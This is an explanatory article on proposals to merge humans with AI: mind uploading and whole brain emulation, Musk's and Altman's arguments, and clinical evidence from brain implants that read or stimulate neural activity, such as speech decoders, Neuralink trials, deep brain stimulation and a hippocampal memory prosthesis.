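# Merging humans with AI: brain implants, mind uploading and the question of who survives

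## What merging with AI means and the routes proposed

Merging with AI is the idea that people should join their minds to artificial intelligence, or move them into computers, rather than stay as they are alongside machines that may come to outthink them. Its best-known backers today are Elon Musk, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink, and Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, but the idea is much older than either company. People use the word "merge" for very different things, from putting electrodes in a living brain to copying a brain in software. In the strict sense, a merger aims to combine a human mind and an AI system into one mind, so consulting a chatbot does not count.

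### Neurons, reading and writing

Neurons are the brain's signalling cells. A neuron fires by sending a spike, an electrical pulse lasting about a thousandth of a second, down a fibre called the axon. The axon usually meets another neuron at a junction called a synapse, where the spike releases chemicals that make the receiving cell more or less likely to fire. Synapses grow, shrink, appear and vanish with experience. This plasticity is how a brain learns and remembers, so a map of someone's neurons and synapses, called a connectome, ought to hold a good part of what that person knows.

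Reading a brain means recording its activity and working out what the activity stands for. Writing means changing that activity from outside, with a signal such as electrical current, light or sound. A brain–computer interface (BCI) does one or both. Ashlee Vance's *The Merge*, a cover story for LIFE magazine, describes the first person to receive Neuralink's implant, Noland Arbaugh, who was paralysed from the neck down in an accident. In January 2024 a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into Arbaugh's motor cortex, a region that controls movement. The implant reads his brain activity by picking up signals from nearby neurons, which software called a decoder turns into cursor movements. Vance writes of AI "fused right into his brain", a phrase that implies much more than control of a cursor.

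### Why a good imitation is not an emulation

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew out of a workshop in Oxford, borrows terms from computer science to distinguish two ways a computer model can match a brain. A simulation reproduces a system's outputs, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causal steps that lead to them, at some chosen level of detail. For instance, software that emulates an old computer copies what the processor and memory do to the stored information, but not the currents in the wires.

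Sandberg and Bostrom also define simulation and emulation formally. A system has a state x that changes by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) for an input I, and its output is O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with state X, update rule F and output rule G, simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within a tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the first only if F and f are also the same rule, up to a one-to-one relabelling of states. This excludes a model that gets the right outputs through a cleverly built G. No brain model would pass the strict test for long, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, and in a chaotic system the smallest difference at the start grows over time. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's error be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the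 model follows a course the brain might have taken.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adopts the same distinction and illustrates it with a diary. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, trained on everything a person has written in a diary may reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly. But if a friend asks about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely make one up, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would either find the memory or report that it was missing. The diary contains too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

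Recording more of a person's life may not be enough to reconstruct their mind. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a lifetime's record of experiences and actions would contain less than 2×10^14 bits. They compare this with at least 10^14 synaptic strengths, spread among about 10^22 possible connections. Without prior knowledge of the wiring, listing which connections exist would take about 28 bits per synapse, or more than ten times as many bits as the whole recording. This is only a rough gauge, because brains have regularities that would shorten the list. Still, if a chatbot sounds just like someone, that is very weak evidence that it contains anything of that person's mind.

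A whole brain emulation covers an entire brain, which Zanichelli and colleagues take to mean at least 90% of its neurons. An upload is an emulation of one particular person's brain, meant to have that person's memories and character. A model can count as an emulation and still be a poor one, because Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness as a separate quantity, to be measured against the living brain.

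### Three routes

Gradual replacement has the longest history. Sandberg and Bostrom trace it to the scientist J. D. Bernal, who in 1929 imagined exchanging brain cells for synthetic ones without any break in consciousness. The roboticist Hans Moravec turned this idea into a procedure in his book *Mind Children* (1988) and adapted a shorter account from it in *After Life* (1989). While the patient is awake, a robot surgeon places a hand equipped with microscopic instruments on the brain, maps the top few millimetres, records the pulses passing between the neurons there, and writes a program that models that layer. Patient and surgeon compare the program's signals with the tissue's until the two nearly match. The patient then gets a button. While it is pressed, electrodes replace the layer's signals to the rest of the brain with the program's. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon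 makes the connection permanent, removes the tissue and moves on to the next layer. This continues until the skull is empty and, in Moravec's account, the mind is running on the computer.

The button is a clever touch, though all it can deliver is the patient's report that nothing has changed. Sandberg and Bostrom had a more practical worry. The equipment would have to scan living tissue that keeps changing, and connect to it at scales below a thousandth of a millimetre while it works. Anyone with equipment that good could take a brain apart and scan the pieces, which is easier, so they did not expect gradual replacement to come first. (The new parts need not be electronic. Some researchers would use fresh biological tissue.)

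Scan-and-copy is the easier procedure, though still difficult. Technicians preserve a brain chemically, cut it into very thin slices, image the slices, and trace every neuron and synapse through the stack. Software then turns the map into a running model and connects it to a simulated or robotic body. The method usually destroys the brain, since a living one moves with every heartbeat and no known scanner can resolve its synapses from outside the skull. Sandberg and Bostrom's central hypothesis is that a sufficiently complete list of the brain's parts, with the local rules by which each part affects its neighbours, would be enough, even if nobody understood how the whole brain produces thought. The resulting file can run on two machines at once, so one person might have several continuers, which philosophers call branching.

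The remaining route leaves the living brain in place and links it to an AI through an implant that would have to write to the brain as well as read from it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) predicted human-level AI around 2029 and an effective merging of humans with computers around 2045, according to Fortune (2026). Kurzweil's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, a summary of a sequel from 2024, describes how this would work. In the late 2030s, robots the size of red blood cells would enter the brain through its capillaries and wirelessly connect its top layer to digital neurons in the cloud. Kurzweil expects this to increase intelligence a millionfold. Speaking to Science Friday about the new book, he kept the 2045 date and said people would by then be able to shift their awareness between the brain and the cloud.

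If the outside part kept growing, this route might end close to an upload, with so much of the person stored elsewhere that the brain was no longer essential. Sandberg and Bostrom considered that possibility in 2008 but did not count it as brain emulation. They found its feasibility "ill-defined given current knowledge", and a forecast of nanorobots does little to clarify it.

### Musk's case and Altman's

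Musk started Neuralink in 2016, and his reasons have shifted somewhat since. At the World Government Summit in Dubai, according to ITPro's *Elon Musk*, he said that a closer merger of biological and digital intelligence was "mostly about the bandwidth", above all the speed at which people can output information. He put that speed at 10 bits per second, against a trillion for computers. In a 2018 television interview, reported in Axios' *Elon Musk*, he emphasized survival. He said that humans had pushed the other primates into small corners of the world, and that a more intelligent AI might do the same to humans. He argued that "symbiosis" with AI would prevent this and also keep governments and large corporations from monopolizing intelligence. Musk added that phones and computers already form an extra layer on human thinking.

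A year later, in a speech quoted by Verdict, Musk said that even if AI turns out benign, "we will be left behind", whereas a fast enough interface would give people the option of going along. Axios' *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI* (2019) reports that the plan starts with treatments for paralysis and brain disease, as a stepping stone to implants in healthy people. In September 2026 Musk again talked about bandwidth. *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026), from the Chinese business news site 每经网, reports him as saying that human communication peaks at around 100 bits per second, and that unless it gets faster, an AI talking to people will be like people talking to trees. He said that anything that speeds it up will improve alignment between people and machines, that is, how well the machines' aims fit human ones.

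So Musk has offered at least three reasons for merging with AI: to protect people from it, to keep up with it, and to make it easier to align. One of these could be sound even if the others are not. For example, a faster channel might make people's wishes clearer to an AI without protecting them from an AI that ignored those wishes.

Altman's case is more compact. It appeared in 2017 as a short essay, Altman's *The Merge*, and runs roughly like this:

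1. The merge has already begun. Phones tell people what to do, social media feeds determine how they feel, and people in turn improve the algorithms. Humans and AI are co-evolving.
2. Probably nothing can stop this. Unless humanity destroys itself first, superhuman AI, genetic enhancement and brain–machine interfaces are all going to arrive.
3. If two species want the same thing and only one can have it, they will come into conflict. Here the thing is to be the dominant species.
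4. A merge is therefore "probably our best-case scenario", because it would put everyone on one team whose members care about each other's well-being.

Altman says a merge looks better than the other outcomes, but not that it will go well. In the alternative his essay describes, humans serve as a "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, then fade into a side branch of evolution. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control.

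Altman defines merging very broadly. "We could plug electrodes into our brains," he writes, "or we could all just become really close friends with a chatbot." The second option fits badly with the third step of the argument, because close friends are still two parties and may both want a position that only one can hold. Either merging means becoming one agent, which friendship does not achieve, or it means getting on well, which people working on AI alignment pursue without implants. Whether becoming one agent would end the conflict or only move it inside that agent is a question for the strategic arguments about merging.

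Altman (2025) writes in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the merge happens slowly". He says high-bandwidth brain–computer interfaces might exist by about 2035, and that some people will choose to "plug in" while many live much as before. He has also backed Merge Labs, a company whose approach eWeek's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Bets on Mind-Reading Tech* describes as an interface without surgery.

### What would have to be true

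These proposals rest on five separate claims: that engineers can build the link or the copy, that the result is conscious, that it is the same person, that it is a single agent, and that it can compete with AI systems that have no human part. Any one of these could be false even if the others were true.

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish the first three claims. In their criteria, an "individual brain emulation" behaves more like one particular brain than like any other and retains most of its memories and skills. A "mind emulation" is also conscious. A "personal identity emulation" continues the original person, so that someone facing the procedure could rationally look forward to the upload's future as their own. They examined only the engineering criteria and left open how far meeting those would settle the others. Zanichelli and colleagues likewise leave out consciousness and the preservation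 of personality. Even complete success by the engineering literature's criteria would therefore establish only the first claim, which would not help a customer decide whether to undergo the procedure.

The routes also depend on different claims. With an implant, the person's own brain carries on, so consciousness and identity are not much in doubt at the outset. The difficulty is whether the connected brain and AI make one agent or two. A plain upload, made by scanning and copying a brain, contains no AI and is as much a single agent as the person was, but someone has to show that it is conscious and that the original person has survived. Gradual replacement appeals to people mainly because it seems to make survival easier to believe in.

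The claim about holding one's own may conflict with the claim about identity. Moravec wanted a way for "you and I, personally" to share in the future of intelligent machines, and he dismissed transplanting the brain into a robot body because that would leave its limited intelligence unchanged. The upload in *After Life* therefore speeds itself up a thousandfold, edits out boredom and enlarges its memory. It then trades memories and skills with other minds, because theirs will often be better, until most of what it remembers happened to someone else. Moravec writes that at that point "concepts of life, death, and identity will lose their present meaning", which seems at odds with his aim of personal survival.

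## Clinical trials of implants that read brain activity

Linking a living brain to a machine has the most direct evidence of the three routes, because people already live with implants. Most of that evidence is about reading brain activity, and nearly all of it comes from people paralysed by disease or injury.

### A speech implant in daily use

The most detailed record of everyday use is of a man researchers call T15. He has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually destroys the nerve cells controlling voluntary movement. By 2023, when he was 45, he could still move his eyes and, a little, his neck, but his speech had become very hard to understand. That summer, surgeons placed four arrays of 64 electrodes each in the part of his motor cortex that controls speech.

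*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports that T15 used the implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over about 19 months. He talked with family and friends, sent emails, joined video calls and kept a full-time job. He produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words per minute. Without the implant, he communicated at 6.8 words per minute through expert interpreters of his speech, or 6.3 with a mouse he steered with his head.

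For the first 280 days a research assistant had to supervise, and the participant averaged 3.7 hours of use a day. His carers then took over the setup, which took about 20 minutes. They connected cables to sockets fixed to his skull and switched on a cart of computers, and he ran the system himself after that. He used it on 364 of the next 397 days, and his daily average rose to 9.5 hours.

When researchers asked T15 to say sentences shown on a screen, the latest version of the decoder got 99.2% of the words right. In daily life, he rated 53.3% of sentences as exactly right, corrected another 12.9% himself and called 26.1% mostly correct. The daily figure is lower partly because it counts whole sentences, and one wrong word makes a sentence wrong. But his sentences averaged just under 11 words, and at 99.2% accuracy per word, about 92% of sentences that long should be perfect if errors fall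 independently. So free conversation was clearly harder than the test, although the daily figures also include months with an older decoder.

Accuracy also fell at higher speed. In prompted tests, T15 exceeded 99% accuracy at about 31 words per minute when he tried to speak aloud, and reached 96.5% at about 50 words per minute when he only mouthed the words. The most accurate way of speaking is probably not the fastest.

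### From voltage to words

The route from T15's neurons to a sentence on the screen has five steps.

1. Each electrode picks up a small voltage from the neurons around it. The hardware samples this voltage 30,000 times a second.
2. Software keeps only the frequencies between 250 and 5,000 cycles per second, where spikes show up, and subtracts noise that the electrodes have in common.
3. It then boils each voltage trace down to two spike features. One is the number of times the voltage dips below a threshold, which is a rough count of nearby spikes. The other is the power of the signal in the spike band. With 256 electrodes, that makes 512 numbers every 20 milliseconds.
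4. The decoder, a neural network, turns this stream into probabilities. Every 80 milliseconds it gives one for each of the 39 phonemes of American English (the basic sounds of speech, such as the "k" in "cat"), one for silence, and one for a blank that helps line up sounds with signals during training.
5. A language model searches a vocabulary of more than 125,000 words for the sequence that best fits both the phonemes and ordinary English. When T15 finishes, a larger language model ranks the candidates again. A synthetic voice that resembles his own from before the illness can then read the sentence out.

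Cursor control starts the same way, except that T15 imagines moving his hand. A separate decoder then converts the features into a direction, a speed and clicks.

Training a decoder requires examples in which the intended words are known. Card and colleagues used the prompted sentences, plus everyday sentences that T15 had marked as correct. The software kept retraining in the background while he talked, because his brain signals drift from day to day.

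The decoder detects attempts to move the mouth rather than thoughts. T15 switched from trying to speak aloud to mouthing words because it tired him less, and his everyday speed rose from about 30 words per minute to more than 50.

The language model also shapes the mistakes. Because it favours likely English, a misread phoneme seldom produces gibberish. One sentence that T15 rated as mostly correct came out as "he was also creating a video game for killer whales". A listener might take that for an odd remark instead of an error. (Whether users feel that such sentences are their own is a matter for the case studies on agency.)

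### Earlier speech trials, and newer kinds of output

Progress up to this point was quick. Mavrych, Bolgova and colleagues (2026), in *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, review the main results, each from a single participant. In 2023 one system decoded attempted speech at 62 words per minute. It got 9.1% of words wrong with a vocabulary of 50 words and 23.8% wrong with 125,000. Another, also from 2023, used electrodes on the brain's surface and reached 78 words per minute with a 25% error rate, while animating a face on a screen. In 2024 a third achieved 97.5% word accuracy, sustained for more than eight months. (The review's summary table lists 62 as an accuracy, but it is a speed.)

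The participant in the 2024 study was T15, so the two most accurate results in the field come from one man, and nobody knows how typical he is. Mavrych and colleagues advise treating all such figures as proof of concept.

Converting speech to text delays conversation. With the newest decoder, T15's system took a median of 1.8 seconds after he stopped speaking to settle on the final wording, and about five seconds for sentences of 20 words or more. In 2025 researchers tried to reduce this delay by producing sound continuously from brain activity while the person is still trying to speak. Mavrych and colleagues call this a shift towards real-time voice. It should make it easier to interrupt and joke, and perhaps to sing.

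Communicating through inner speech, the words a person thinks without trying to say them, would take even less effort. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, notes that recent systems can reconstruct some of the meaning of imagined language. But the brain also activates words that a person is reading, suppressing or merely considering. A decoder picks up more of these words as it moves from attempted speech toward unspoken thought, so the user has to select or confirm what it sends. Jiang argues that this confirmation will increasingly determine how fast people can communicate.

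Implants can also produce text from attempted finger movements. *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (2026) describes two participants, one with ALS and one with a spinal cord injury, who typed this way. According to the hospital group Mass General Brigham, each letter corresponds to one finger going up, down or curling. The faster typist reached 22 words per minute with 1.6% of words wrong, and calibration took as few as 30 sentences. This is slower than T15's speech, but typing suits people who want to write in private.

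### Measuring a cursor in bits per second

Words per minute do not work for a cursor, so researchers use the bit rate. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, and a choice among eight carries three. Pandarinath, Nuyujukian and colleagues (2017), in *High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface*, measured it with a grid of squares. The computer highlights one square at random, the participant moves the cursor there and selects it, and another lights up. The score is

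B = log₂(N − 1) × (C − E) / t

where N is the number of targets, C the number of correct selections, E the number of incorrect ones and t the time in seconds. If errors outnumber correct selections, the score is zero. The formula subtracts errors because on a real keyboard each wrong letter costs an extra press of the delete key. It uses N − 1 because one of the N keys would have to be that delete key.

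Neuralink's version of the test has a 35 × 35 grid, or 1,225 targets. If someone makes 53 correct selections and 3 wrong ones in a minute, the net is 50. Each net selection counts as log₂(1,224), or about 10.26 bits, so the score is 10.26 × 50 / 60, or roughly 8.5 bits per second. On a 6 × 6 grid, each selection counts as only 5.13 bits, so the same score would take 100 net selections a minute. Neuralink's public copy of the test, *Play Webgrid*, also factors in the number of click types. If it treats left, right and middle clicks as further options, the same 50 selections on the 35 × 35 grid would score about 9.9 bits per second.

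The three participants in the 2017 study averaged 2.2, 3.7 and 1.4 bits per second on a 6 × 6 grid. T15 averaged 2.9 on a 14 × 14 grid with his implant and 0.8 with an eye tracker. On a 6 × 6 grid with bigger squares, he averaged 1.67 with the implant and 2.59 with the eye tracker, so the implant was faster only when the targets were small. Comparing bit rates across laboratories is therefore risky unless the grids match, and a cheap camera can still compete with an implant on some tasks.

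### Neuralink's results

Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first participant, scored 4.6 bits per second in his first research session, according to the company's *PRIME Study Progress Update* (2024), and soon reached 8. In the weeks after surgery, many of the implant's 64 threads, which carry 16 electrodes each, slipped out of his brain, and his daily best fell to about 2.

Popular Science's *85% of Neuralink implant wires are already detached, says patient* reports Arbaugh's account that about 870 of the 1,024 electrodes had stopped working and that his brain had shifted in his skull by up to three times what the company expected. Rather than operate again, Neuralink rewrote the software to draw more on the combined activity of many neurons, and his scores recovered. The fan site ElonX, in *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*, puts his later record at 9.51 bits per second,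 with only about 15% of the electrodes active.

When Neuralink operated on its second participant, it reduced the brain's movement during surgery and the gap between the implant and the brain. Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* on the operation reports no thread retraction. But Musk said only about 39% of the electrodes were working, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*, so apparently many of a thread's electrodes can lack a useful signal even when the thread stays in place.

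By January 2026 Neuralink had 21 participants. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), another fan site's account of a company update, gives 8 to 10 bits per second as the range for able-bodied people with a mouse and says several participants had exceeded it. One passed 10 within a week. Participants with ALS typed at up to 40 words per minute by imagining finger movements, almost twice the speed in the published typing study, though Tesla North gives no error rate. Neuralink hopes to reach 140 in a speech trial called VOICE. (It also plans a vision implant, which would write to the brain.)

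The company reported these numbers itself, and they are skewed towards good days. For example, Neuralink's chart for Arbaugh shows daily peaks. The mouse range is not an upper limit either, since ElonX reports that a Neuralink employee once scored 17.1. Even so, matching an ordinary mouse user is a real achievement for people with paralysis.

In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed Neuralink to begin a pivotal trial called LINK (Dent, 2026, *Neuralink Receives FDA Approval For 'Pivotal' Brain Implant Trial In ALS Patients*). A pivotal trial is the main study on which a company bases its request to sell a device. More than 30 people had already received the implant in earlier studies. unwire.hk's *Neuralink 腦機試驗獲批 首評估「漸凍症」患者長用操控電腦* (2026) adds that LINK will enrol adults with ALS who have a reliable carer and little or no use of their hands, and that each should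 expect to take part for about 24 months. Neuralink's announcement did not give the number of participants or the trial sites. If the results are good, the company must still apply for approval, and the FDA's review could take another 12 to 18 months.

In 2025 the FDA cleared Precision Neuroscience's thin film of electrodes, which lies on the brain's surface, for use up to 30 days at a time, according to Mavrych and colleagues. Chinese regulators have approved what Blackwell (2026), on the website Live in the Future, calls the first commercial invasive brain implant. We can infer little from the approval about the device's speed, and Blackwell's article is weak evidence that it came first.

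### The 10 bits per second problem

Musk predicted much higher rates in a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Elon Musk*). He expected 100 bits per second, then 1,000, and perhaps a megabit within five years, which would be faster than anyone could type or speak. His prediction assumes that people have much more to communicate than typing and speech allow.

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) give reasons to doubt it. They start with a fast typist, who types 120 words per minute, or 10 characters a second. Because English is so predictable, each character carries only about one bit of information, and the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Meister also explained the figure to The Transmitter by saying that a typist could produce any of about 1,000 strings of letters in the next second, and 1,000 is roughly 2 to the power of 10.

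Applied to text from implants, the same arithmetic gives these rates, if errors are ignored:

| Channel | Words per minute | Bits per second | Source of the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| T15 through an interpreter | 6.8 | 0.6 | Card and colleagues |
| Typing by attempted finger movement | 22 | 1.8 | *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing* |
| Neuralink's fastest typing | 40 | 3.3 | Tesla North |
| T15's speech implant | 56 | 4.7 | Card and colleagues |
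| Fast typist | 120 | 10 | Zheng and Meister |
| Comfortable narration | 160 | 13 | Zheng and Meister |

Slow fingers and tongues don't seem to be the bottleneck, because people also take in information slowly. Zheng and Meister give the example of solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded. A record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds before covering his eyes. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so he took in 65 bits at about 12 bits per second. Studying the cube took nearly as long as solving it, but should have been far quicker if his hands were what slowed him down. People memorize a shuffled pack of cards at about 18 bits per second, and binary digits at about 5.

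Zheng and Meister's own table lists higher values, including 28 to 45 bits per second for reading, 30 to 50 for recognizing objects and 39 for speech. *What Needs to be Known* (2025) gives speech about 39 bits per second when counting individual sounds, but about 13 when counting words. "Ten" is best read as an order of magnitude. A megabit per second would still be 20,000 times the highest value in the table.

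A more basic objection is that the estimate leaves out everything people do without thinking. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said that including processes such as walking could give much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). Paradromics, an implant company with an obvious interest in the answer, calculates that describing a person's posture alone takes about 465 bits per second (14 × log₂(10) × 10), assuming 14 groups of joints with 10 possible positions each, recorded 10 times a second.

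The calculation is correct, but it treats every joint as a separate free choice. Jiang explains why Zheng and Meister would not treat them that way. Turning one face of a Rubik's cube takes only a small decision, and practised movement programs, the spinal cord and the sense of touch handle the grip and fine corrections. An implant that read those details could be excellent for steering a robot arm. But the details would give an AI little information about what the person wants, and Musk's argument about bandwidth depends on that information.

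Jiang acknowledges that all the measurements come from people acting through a body, so they cannot rule out a faster stream of plans or meanings inside the brain. Nobody has measured such a stream. Anthony Zador, another neuroscientist, told Scientific American that conscious thought seems to have a natural speed limit, which "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass".

Arbaugh's case fits that view, though it is only one case. ElonX reports that the implant's electrodes collect about 200 megabits per second of raw data, some 20 million times his bit rate. After losing most of his electrodes, he beat his old record. The number of electrodes does not seem to have limited his performance, at least for moving a cursor.

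### A benchmark from sheep

Paradromics' *Think Fast* reports an apparent breakthrough, a rate of more than 200 bits per second with a delay of 56 milliseconds. It describes this as over 20 times the rate first reported for systems like Neuralink's, and well above the roughly 40 bits per second of transcribed human speech.

Researchers implanted the company's device over (or in) the auditory cortex of sheep, which processes sound, and played sequences of tones. Software then decoded the tones from the brain activity. The score is the mutual information between the tones played and the tones decoded, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. In a demonstration with text, five tones stood for each letter.

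In this test, information passes from a loudspeaker through the sheep's ears and out through the implant, without the sheep choosing or expressing anything. Neuralink's test instead measures how fast a person can make selections. High rates are much less surprising for sensory information, because the senses take in far more than behaviour puts out. Zheng and Meister estimate that the light-detecting cone cells in one human eye have a capacity of about 1.6 gigabits per second.

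The benchmark shows that the hardware can carry a lot of information quickly, and the company measured this over 10 months after implantation, which gives some evidence of durability. Paradromics itself says that engineering tests do not replace tests with users. It calls its own rate 100 to 200 times faster than the reported performance of Synchron, a rival that places its electrodes inside a blood vessel. That implies 1 to 2 bits per second for Synchron, but the comparison is weak because people used Synchron's device, while Paradromics tested its own in sheep listening to tones. Synchron's approach avoids opening the skull, and a patient might reasonably accept a slower cursor in exchange.

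### What this means for healthy users

None of these trials was blinded. Everyone knew who had a working implant, and nobody received a sham one. This matters less for measuring decoding accuracy than it would for testing a painkiller, because the sentence on the screen can be checked against the prompt. It matters more for T15's ratings of his own sentences and for any claim that an implant improves someone's life.

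The bigger obstacle is that healthy people can already speak faster than the implant allows. T15's implant made him about eight times faster than his alternatives, but it would slow someone who speaks at 160 words per minute to about a third of their normal speed. Jiang makes the general point that early gains come from bypassing damaged pathways, which healthy people don't have.

Decoding would probably work in a healthy brain. But today's implants read signals for attempted movement, which already reach the muscles in a healthy person. To be useful to such a person, an implant would have to convey something the muscles do not, such as inner speech, faster than talking, and no trial has shown an implant doing this.

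Safety for healthy people is also much less certain than the number of satisfied users suggests. If none of 30 people suffers a particular complication, the true rate could still be almost 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That risk may be acceptable to someone who cannot speak, but it is probably not worth taking just to prompt a chatbot faster. Trials also exclude many people whom a consumer product would eventually reach. Neuralink's VOICE trial, for instance, excludes people with a psychiatric disorder, poorly controlled diabetes or a need for MRI scans, according to the registry entry copied by Clinical Trials Finder. LINK should reduce the uncertainty about harm, but it enrols only people with ALS, so it cannot test whether anyone with working hands would benefit from the implant.

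## Experiments that send signals into the brain or graft tissue onto it

Speech and cursor implants carry information out of the brain. To share in someone's thinking, an AI must also put information into it. Much less has been achieved in that direction, although the most successful implant of all sends information in.

### Why writing is harder than reading

An implant that sends signals into the brain has to produce the right activity in tissue that is already carrying out other functions, whereas a speech decoder needs only a consistent relation between the activity of a few hundred neurons and the word a person is trying to say.

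Electric current spreads, so an electrode cannot pick out one neuron. Stoney, Thompson and Asanuma (1968), in *Excitation of pyramidal tract cells by intracortical microstimulation*, measured the effect in cats. The current needed to fire a cell grows with the square of its distance r from the electrode's tip:

I = K r²

For their cells, K averaged about 1,300 microamps per square millimetre, though it varies widely between cell types. At 150 microamps, a current used in one of the memory trials below, r is about 0.34 millimetres. A sphere of that radius in human cortex holds very roughly 5,000 neurons. Not all of them will fire, but those that do will fire together, whereas neighbouring neurons normally fire at different times and often represent different things. The current also excites passing fibres from cells much further away.

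Smaller electrodes help only up to a point. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) explain in *Full‐Stack Architectures for Intelligent Brain‐Computer Interfaces* that shrinking an electrode reduces its contact with the tissue, which raises its electrical resistance, and that the limited charge an electrode can hold restricts stimulation. Stiffness is also a problem, because gold is millions of times stiffer than brain tissue (about 78 gigapascals compared with 1 to 10 kilopascals). As the brain moves, the metal rubs against it, and the scar that forms around the metal weakens the connection.

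Writing information into the brain also requires knowing which signals to send. The areas that handle the senses and movement are laid out as maps, so a surgeon can put an electrode in the part for the thumb, switch it on and ask the patient what they feel. Nobody has a map like this for a thought such as "the lease runs out in March". The neurons involved are probably scattered, take part in many other thoughts, and differ from one person to the next.

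### Sound, touch and points of light

About a million people have received cochlear implants, which Mavrych and colleagues call the most successful sensory prosthesis. A microphone picks up sound, a processor splits it into frequency bands, and up to about two dozen electrodes pass the bands on to the auditory nerve. Many users can follow speech on the telephone. The implant works so well partly because it stimulates the edge of the nervous system, where the code is simple and position along the inner ear stands for pitch. The brain learns to interpret the signals, usually after months of practice.

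To provide a sense of touch, an implant must send signals into the brain. In *A brain-computer interface that evokes tactile sensations improves robotic arm control* (Flesher, Downey and colleagues, 2021), one paralysed man moved a robotic arm through electrodes in his motor cortex. Sensors in the robot's hand triggered other electrodes in the brain area for touch, so he felt contact as if on his own hand. Although the signal was crude, his median time to pick up and move an object fell from 20.9 seconds to 10.2.

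Stimulating the visual cortex produces phosphenes, which are flashes or points of light. Fernández, Alfaro and colleagues (2021), in *Visual percepts evoked with an intracortical 96-channel microelectrode array inserted in human occipital cortex*, implanted 96 electrodes for six months in a 57-year-old woman who had been blind for 16 years. She could make out some letters and the edges of objects. Phosphenes tend to merge into a blob when researchers activate several electrodes at once to draw a letter. Beauchamp, Oswalt and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic stimulation of visual cortex produces form vision in sighted and blind humans*, instead activated electrodes in sequence, as if tracing the letter on the patient's palm. Blind participants recognized up to 86 shapes a minute this way. However, the shapes came from a small set, and a sequence of simple outlines conveys far less than a view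 of a room.

### Movement and mood

Deep brain stimulation (DBS) sends electrical pulses into a structure well below the cortex. In Deuschl, Schade-Brittinger and colleagues' *A Randomized Trial of Deep-Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* (2006), with 156 patients, stimulation improved scores for movement without medication by about 41% and quality of life by about 25%. Mavrych and colleagues cite a five-year study in which people with dystonia of the neck, which twists the head out of position, improved by about 57%. Newer stimulators also detect a brain rhythm of 13 to 30 cycles per second that tracks the severity of Parkinson's symptoms, and adjust the pulses to match.

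Results for mood are less consistent. Early studies of depression, in which everyone knew the stimulator was on, reported good effects. *Subcallosal cingulate deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression* (Holtzheimer, Husain and colleagues, 2017) then reported a blinded comparison in 90 patients. After six months, 20% of those with the stimulator on had responded, compared with 17% of those with it off. DBS for obsessive–compulsive disorder has stronger evidence behind it and has regulatory approval.

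Even where DBS works very well, it carries hardly any information. The pulses contain no message about how to walk. They seem to disrupt a faulty rhythm, and the patient's own circuits then do the walking. (Some patients feel changed by it, which the case studies take up.)

### The memory prosthesis

The closest thing to writing a thought comes from work on the hippocampus, a structure deep in each side of the brain that forms new memories. Signals pass through it from a region called CA3 to one called CA1. A hippocampal prosthesis records the firing in CA3, uses a mathematical model to predict the firing that should follow in CA1, and stimulates CA1 in that pattern. According to *Evolving Applications, Technological Challenges and Future Opportunities in Neuromodulation*, this distinguishes the prosthesis from ordinary deep brain stimulation, which delivers the same pulses whatever the brain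 is doing.

The approach started in animals. In *Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus*, researchers recorded patterns from trained rats and played them into the hippocampus of rats that had not encountered the harder version of the task. The recipients did better, which suggests that rats share some of the code, at least for a simple task. In 2018, members of the same research programme tried the method in a small group of people with epilepsy and reported that their memory for pictures improved by about 35%. The timing of the pulses matters. According to *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*, patterns from the model clearly outperform random stimulation of equal strength and frequency.

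That version did not depend on what the person was trying to remember. Roeder, She and colleagues (2024), in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, went after content. Their 14 participants already had electrodes in the hippocampus so that doctors could locate the source of their seizures. The experiment ran as follows:

1. Each participant looked at pictures from five categories (animals, buildings, plants, tools and vehicles) while the electrodes recorded single neurons.
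2. A model worked out a four-second firing pattern for each category in that person, and removed whatever the categories had in common.
3. In a later session, the participant saw new pictures while the electrodes played the pattern for a category.
4. After a delay, the participant tried to recognize those pictures among others they had not seen.

Stimulation significantly changed performance in 22.4% of the combinations of patient and category, with almost two improvements for each decline. Among the six people with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain, performance changed in 37.9% of combinations, with more than four improvements for each decline. Hardly anyone with a good memory benefited.

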